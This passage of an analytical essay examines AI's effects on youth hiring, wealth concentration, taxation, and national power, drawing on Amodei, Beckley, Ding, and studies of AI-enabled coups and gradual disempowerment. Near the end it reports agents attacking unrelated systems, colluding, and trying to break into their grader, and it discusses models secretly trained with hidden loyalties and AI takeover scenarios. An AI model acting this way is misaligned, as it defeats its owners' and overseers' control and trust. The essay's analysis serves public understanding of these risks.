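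Canadian evidence conflicts with this. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). A weak economy would produce that pattern, because firms that are short of money usually cut recruitment before they lay anyone off. The American and French studies compare exposed jobs with other jobs, which removes the effect of a slump that affects all young people equally, but not the effect of one that hits office work hardest.

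In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan points to occupations where forecasts of replacement have failed. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but the number of radiologists has grown, even though they use AI enthusiastically. Employment of human translators has been roughly stable, although AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. In every case of layoffs blamed on AI that Narayanan and his colleagues examined, the company was already under financial pressure.

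These examples show that AI can do much of an occupation's work without reducing the number of people employed in it. They don't show much about new entrants, because total employment can stay stable while fewer people enter the occupation. Many American farmers kept their old horses after they bought a tractor, so a count of working horses would have understated the drop in demand for new ones. The most useful figure to follow is therefore the gap in hiring between jobs that are exposed to AI and jobs that aren't, especially if hiring in the unexposed jobs recovers.

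### Who owns the machines

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse and most people to live much better anyway, because people also have income from sources such as investments. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. Their argument is right about total income, but ownership of investments is extremely unequal. The poorer half of American households owns about 1% of the shares that households hold, so if dividends replaced wages, that half would receive almost nothing.

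Ownership might also become less equal over time. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past, because production needs both capital and labour. When the rich buy more hammers, workers become scarcer relative to tools and wages rise. If AI replaces workers, this limit on inequality disappears.

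Suppose that two families live on investments that return 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 20%, so their wealth grows by 8% and 2% a year. After fifty years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is 17 times what it was. If the first family started out ten times as rich, it is now more than 170 times as rich. If the second family had also earned wages, those wages would have grown as the first family invested.

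Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds that the argument conflates several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much returns differ between investors and who really pays a tax. The first matters most, because if people keep even a modest set of essential tasks, the brake still works, as in Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario.

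In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a government funded by oil has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it doesn't need their work or their taxes. They argue that AI could weaken the same incentives for governments and companies everywhere. The comparison fits public finances well. In rich countries, about half of tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions, mostly on wages, so if AI replaced paid work, governments would lose much of their financial interest in their citizens earning more.

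Oil has had very different effects in different places. Norway put its oil revenue into a public fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each resident. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a similar fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made average income among the highest in Africa while much of the population stayed poor. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, so it is probably best for a country to decide how to share AI income before that income is large, while voters still have the bargaining power that comes from working.

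AI is harder to tax than oil in one respect, because a company can build its next datacentre in another country but can't move an oilfield. Many countries might have few datacentres and would pay foreign companies for work that their own taxpayers used to do. Trammell and Patel therefore call for a progressive worldwide tax on capital, which they consider essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. No such tax exists, and a country that didn't adopt one could attract investment away from those that did.

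In Restrepo's end state, pay doesn't depend on how much computing power the economy has, so taxing capital would no longer lower wages by discouraging investment, which is the usual objection to such taxes. A heavy tax would still slow growth and so reduce the amount available to share.

Restrepo suggests two ways of sharing the income from computing power. A government could tax the owners of computing power and pay everyone a universal income. If the United States spent 10% of its GDP of about $30 trillion on this, each of its 340 million residents would receive about $8,800 a year. That is too little to replace a salary, but if AI tripled output, the same 10% would provide about $26,000. Alternatively, the public could own computing power, as it owns land or minerals in some countries, and share out the returns. People would have a claim to the income without needing to win a vote on taxes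 every year. But the government would have to buy its stake while AI companies' future profits were still uncertain, and the public would bear the loss if the profits never came.

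## From labour to national power

The owner of an AI workforce could use it to gain power over other people as well as income. In Amodei's thought experiment of January 2026, a national security adviser learns that a country of 50 million geniuses has appeared. In the adviser's place, Amodei would worry about five things:

- The new country might be hostile, and might be able to dominate the world through better weapons, manufacturing, hacking or propaganda.
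- If its people simply follow instructions, terrorists could use some of them to cause far more destruction than they could by themselves.
- A dictator or company that had built the country could use it to gain decisive power over everyone else.
- Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put huge numbers of people out of work or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Its inventions might change the world so quickly that societies became unstable in ways nobody foresaw.

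He thinks a competent official would describe this as possibly the most serious threat to national security ever. He believes the country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. Although the geniuses have no bodies, he argues that they could take control of machines such as self-driving cars and design their own robots. He also points out that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

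Before a workforce can give anyone a chance of ruling the world, it has to produce something, and that output has to be turned into weapons, money or influence. A government, a company or the AI systems themselves also have to direct all of this towards one goal. There is historical evidence on each step.

### Large populations and weak states

In 1820 China had about 380 million people and Britain 21 million. By Angus Maddison's estimates, China's economy was about six times as large. Yet Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 and, together with France, in another from 1856 to 1860. The political scientist Michael Beckley points out that China had 800,000 troops and Britain sent about 7,000.

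Beckley's explanation is that totals such as GDP or the number of soldiers leave out costs. A poor, populous country uses most of what it produces to feed, police and protect its own people, so it has little left for a war. He therefore measures power by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which rewards both size and efficiency. With Maddison's figures for 1870, in billions of dollars at 1990 prices, the calculation is:

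Britain: 100 × 3,190 = 319,000

China: 190 × 530 ≈ 101,000

The units are meaningless, but the ratio puts Britain more than three times ahead of China, although its economy was only about half as large. On the same estimates, China's score was 2.2 times Britain's in 1820, and the two were level in 1850, after Britain had won the First Opium War. Beckley finds Britain far ahead, but the margin depends on the date and on whose estimates are used. Maddison's Chinese figures for this period are little better than guesses.

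By Beckley's measure, AI workers would add more to a country's power than people would. Suppose a country doubles its labour while its capital stays the same, so output rises by a factor of 1.52. If it did this by doubling its population, output per person would fall by a quarter and the measure would rise by only 15%. If it used AI agents instead, its population would stay the same, so output per person would also rise by a factor of 1.52 and the measure would rise 2.3-fold. The measure probably overstates the agents' effect, because some of the power of rich countries in the past came from the experienced engineers and competent officials they usually also had. A small oil exporter, for example, can have a very high GDP per person and still depend on an ally to defend it.

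### From output to weapons

A country with a large economy doesn't automatically have a large army. In 1939 the United States had the world's biggest economy but fewer than 200,000 soldiers, and its factories made under 6,000 aircraft that year, compared with about 96,000 in 1944. Turning this economic strength into military power took about five years and required a world war and an industry with experience of mass-producing cars.

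The datacentre has no such industry of its own. Of the jobs that Amodei gives his geniuses, military strategy and intelligence need the fewest physical inputs. So if AI does change the balance of power, it will probably do so first where the product is software or advice. Amodei's example is from cybersecurity. He argues that the risks to computer systems from Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, proved that AI systems are now tools of strategic importance to whole nations.

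### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In a 2024 book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that a country gains a lasting economic lead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, which takes decades. He thinks this depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology than on having a few brilliant inventors. Many historians and strategists have instead thought that countries rise by dominating the newest industries, which bring them large profits until others catch up. Ding considers that view mostly wrong.

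His best case is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany had outstanding chemists, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The Americans were behind in chemistry, but they used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and their colleges trained many mechanical engineers. The United States, not Germany, overtook Britain in productivity. Similarly, Japan made most of the world's memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But the United States kept its lead. Its firms used computers in more industries and could hire far more software engineers.

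Ding has only a few cases, because few countries have ever become the world's economic leader. He told the think tank ECIPE's podcast (2025) that he was explaining only how technology helped Britain to lead in productivity, not everything that made it a great power. Daniel Drezner headed his review of the book "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a discussion by several scholars. Politics certainly affected how long it took for economic leadership to become military leadership. American output per person passed Britain's early in the twentieth century, but the United States did not build the strongest armed forces until the Second World War.

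If Ding is right, the country with the best AI model may gain less than one whose hospitals, factories and ministries make good use of a slightly older, much cheaper model. This argument counts against China as well as in its favour. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding thinks China is much worse at spreading new technology than people usually assume.

### How much a short lead is worth

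All of Ding's cases come from economies that grew by a few per cent a year, where a short lead over a rival gives little advantage. A country three years ahead of its rival is 6% richer if both grow at 2% a year, and 2.2 times as rich if both grow at 30%.

Amodei makes a much stronger claim, that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. A 2.2-fold difference in output would be far too small for that, but AI's abilities have been improving much faster than any economy. The length of the software tasks models can do has been doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, a three-year lead would be ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. At the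 same rate, a lead of six to twelve months would be a factor of 3 to 10.

Task length does not measure military power. A model that can work a thousand times as long without help might be only a little better at intercepting a missile. A trend this steep is also not certain to last three years.

Even a large lead is temporary if the follower is moving equally fast. A country one year behind will have the leader's present abilities next year. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader speeds up while the follower doesn't, or uses the year to stop the follower. Amodei worries about the leader speeding up, because each generation of AI can help design the next. Limits on experiments and chips constrain this speed-up, as they do any automated research.

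Strategists usually cite the American nuclear monopoly as an example of a leader that had time to stop its rival. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949. During that time the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought America should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, but President Truman disagreed. He had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and Americans did not want another war. The monopoly did not bring domination, partly because the United States was a democracy that had just sent most of its soldiers home.

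The nuclear example is a limited guide to AI, which Amodei calls "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". A bomb can only destroy, while AI also produces income, so governments have a reason to spread it through the economy rather than keep it locked up. AI can also help design better AI, whereas a bomb can't help design a better bomb. Perhaps the most important difference is that extra nuclear weapons eventually add little. A country that could destroy its enemy after being attacked is fairly safe, even if the enemy has ten times as many warheads. Nobody knows whether a weaker AI would protect its owner from a stronger one in the same way.

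Nuclear weapons might still protect the countries that have them, but Amodei isn't sure, because a country of geniuses might learn to find missile submarines or to interfere with the people and systems that control the weapons. An attacker would still have to be extremely confident of success. If a country has ten missile submarines and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, assuming the attempts are independent. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives and fires. But a flaw in a shared communications system could disable every submarine at once, so attacks on such systems are the more serious worry.

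Amodei also suggests that a country could fall under another's control through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. This seems harder to deter with nuclear weapons, since a threat of retaliation works only if both sides know what would trigger it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect states to act earlier. They argue that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed close to giving the rival dominance, and that this threat would discourage everyone from seeking dominance. A government can see a datacentre from space, but it can't easily see how capable the models inside are, so it might attack too early or too late.

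### Who gives the orders

So far "a country" has meant whoever controls the AI, but that could be a very small group. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, whereas AI soldiers and officials might simply obey. In August 1991, for example, hardline Soviet leaders tried to take over the government in Moscow. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was holding out, and the coup collapsed within days.

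*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. It concentrates on three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. A developer could train a model to secretly serve somebody's interests while behaving normally in tests. Or a few people in a company or government could have far better AI than anyone else, and so plan a takeover without the many helpers they would otherwise have to persuade.

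They recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems. Amodei proposes similar rules. He wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and he would give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own. All of these rules are easiest to adopt before anyone has an AI army, because they would be very hard to enforce against the person commanding it.

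In his January essay, Amodei worries about companies as well as governments. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies, by implication including his own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they depended on human workers, consumers, soldiers and voters. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve human interests disappears, as it can in countries that live on oil revenue. Each replacement might make sense to the manager or minister who decides on it. Most people could therefore lose power without anyone seizing it or planning the result, and without any AI system being hostile.

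Rulers who need people have often given them rights, but not always. Britain extended the vote from about 8 million people to 21 million in 1918, after a war that had needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but kept an unequal voting system until 1918. Rights can also outlast the need. Few pensioners fight or pay much income tax, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. This is less reassuring if, as Kulveit and his colleagues expect, AI takes over much of the culture and public debate that shape how people vote.

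Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think humans have it mainly because of their technology and institutions, so they reject the idea that power follows from intelligence. An AI agent can spend money only if somebody gives it an account, and fire a weapon only if somebody connects it to one. Organisations can therefore limit what it may do, monitor it and require a person to approve important actions. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to restrict AI to a few trusted actors would be worse because it would concentrate power.

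In July 1945 about 70 scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb signed a petition asking Truman not to use it unless Japan had first rejected published terms of surrender. They understood the weapon better than any politician, but the petition had no effect.

But agents don't always stay within the access they are given. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the group tried to break into the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Still, it is the clearest evidence so far that many copies of an AI might pursue a goal together against their owner's wishes, as the comparison with a hostile country requires.

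Withholding access from AI also fails when a ruler wants to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against the fear that AI will take power by itself than against the fear of AI-enabled coups. Preventing such a coup depends on whether courts, legislatures and rival agencies can still stop a leader from handing the army and civil service over to AI.

### The comparison in the politics of 2026

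Amodei has used the country of geniuses mainly to argue about China. In January, he said the United States should sell China no chips, chip-making tools or datacentres, because China was several years behind in mass-producing the best chips and the country of geniuses would probably appear within those years. In June, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another and ban AI-powered repression at home. He hopes every country will eventually want to join.

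By September he also wanted American developers to slow down. He thought that AI was improving much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

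President Trump drew a different conclusion from a similar premise. On 29 September he and the heads of several technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", his new official name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The text includes no penalties, but it allows that the promises might one day become law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

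Trump's remark describes AI as a race with a finishing line, like the race for the first atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union had its own bomb only four years after the United States. His view makes most sense if the winner can then stop everyone else from catching up, and that part of the argument has the least historical support.

Chinese commentators took the call for a slowdown as another attempt to hold China back. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to keep Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" over cutting-edge technology. This reaction is unsurprising, because the plan combines an invitation to cooperate with a promise to keep the export controls.

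In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He suggested instead that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If the American lead is six to twelve months and Chinese developers don't slow down, a six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of it. A 60- to 90-day wait could use up between a sixth and a half, and more if repeated for several generations of models. These are upper limits, because engineers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

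Others think he is asking for too little, or is the wrong person to ask. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition between companies is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, instead objects that the plan would give officials a switch to turn off AI development without explaining who would control the officials, and that expensive rules would protect the largest companies from competition.

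Cooperation with China would have to begin with measures that do not depend on who is ahead. Amodei welcomed one such step, a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Both governments have an interest in knowing about a group of AI agents that has escaped its owner's control, whichever country it started in. Agreeing to limit the pace of AI development is harder, because if both sides slowed equally, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States.
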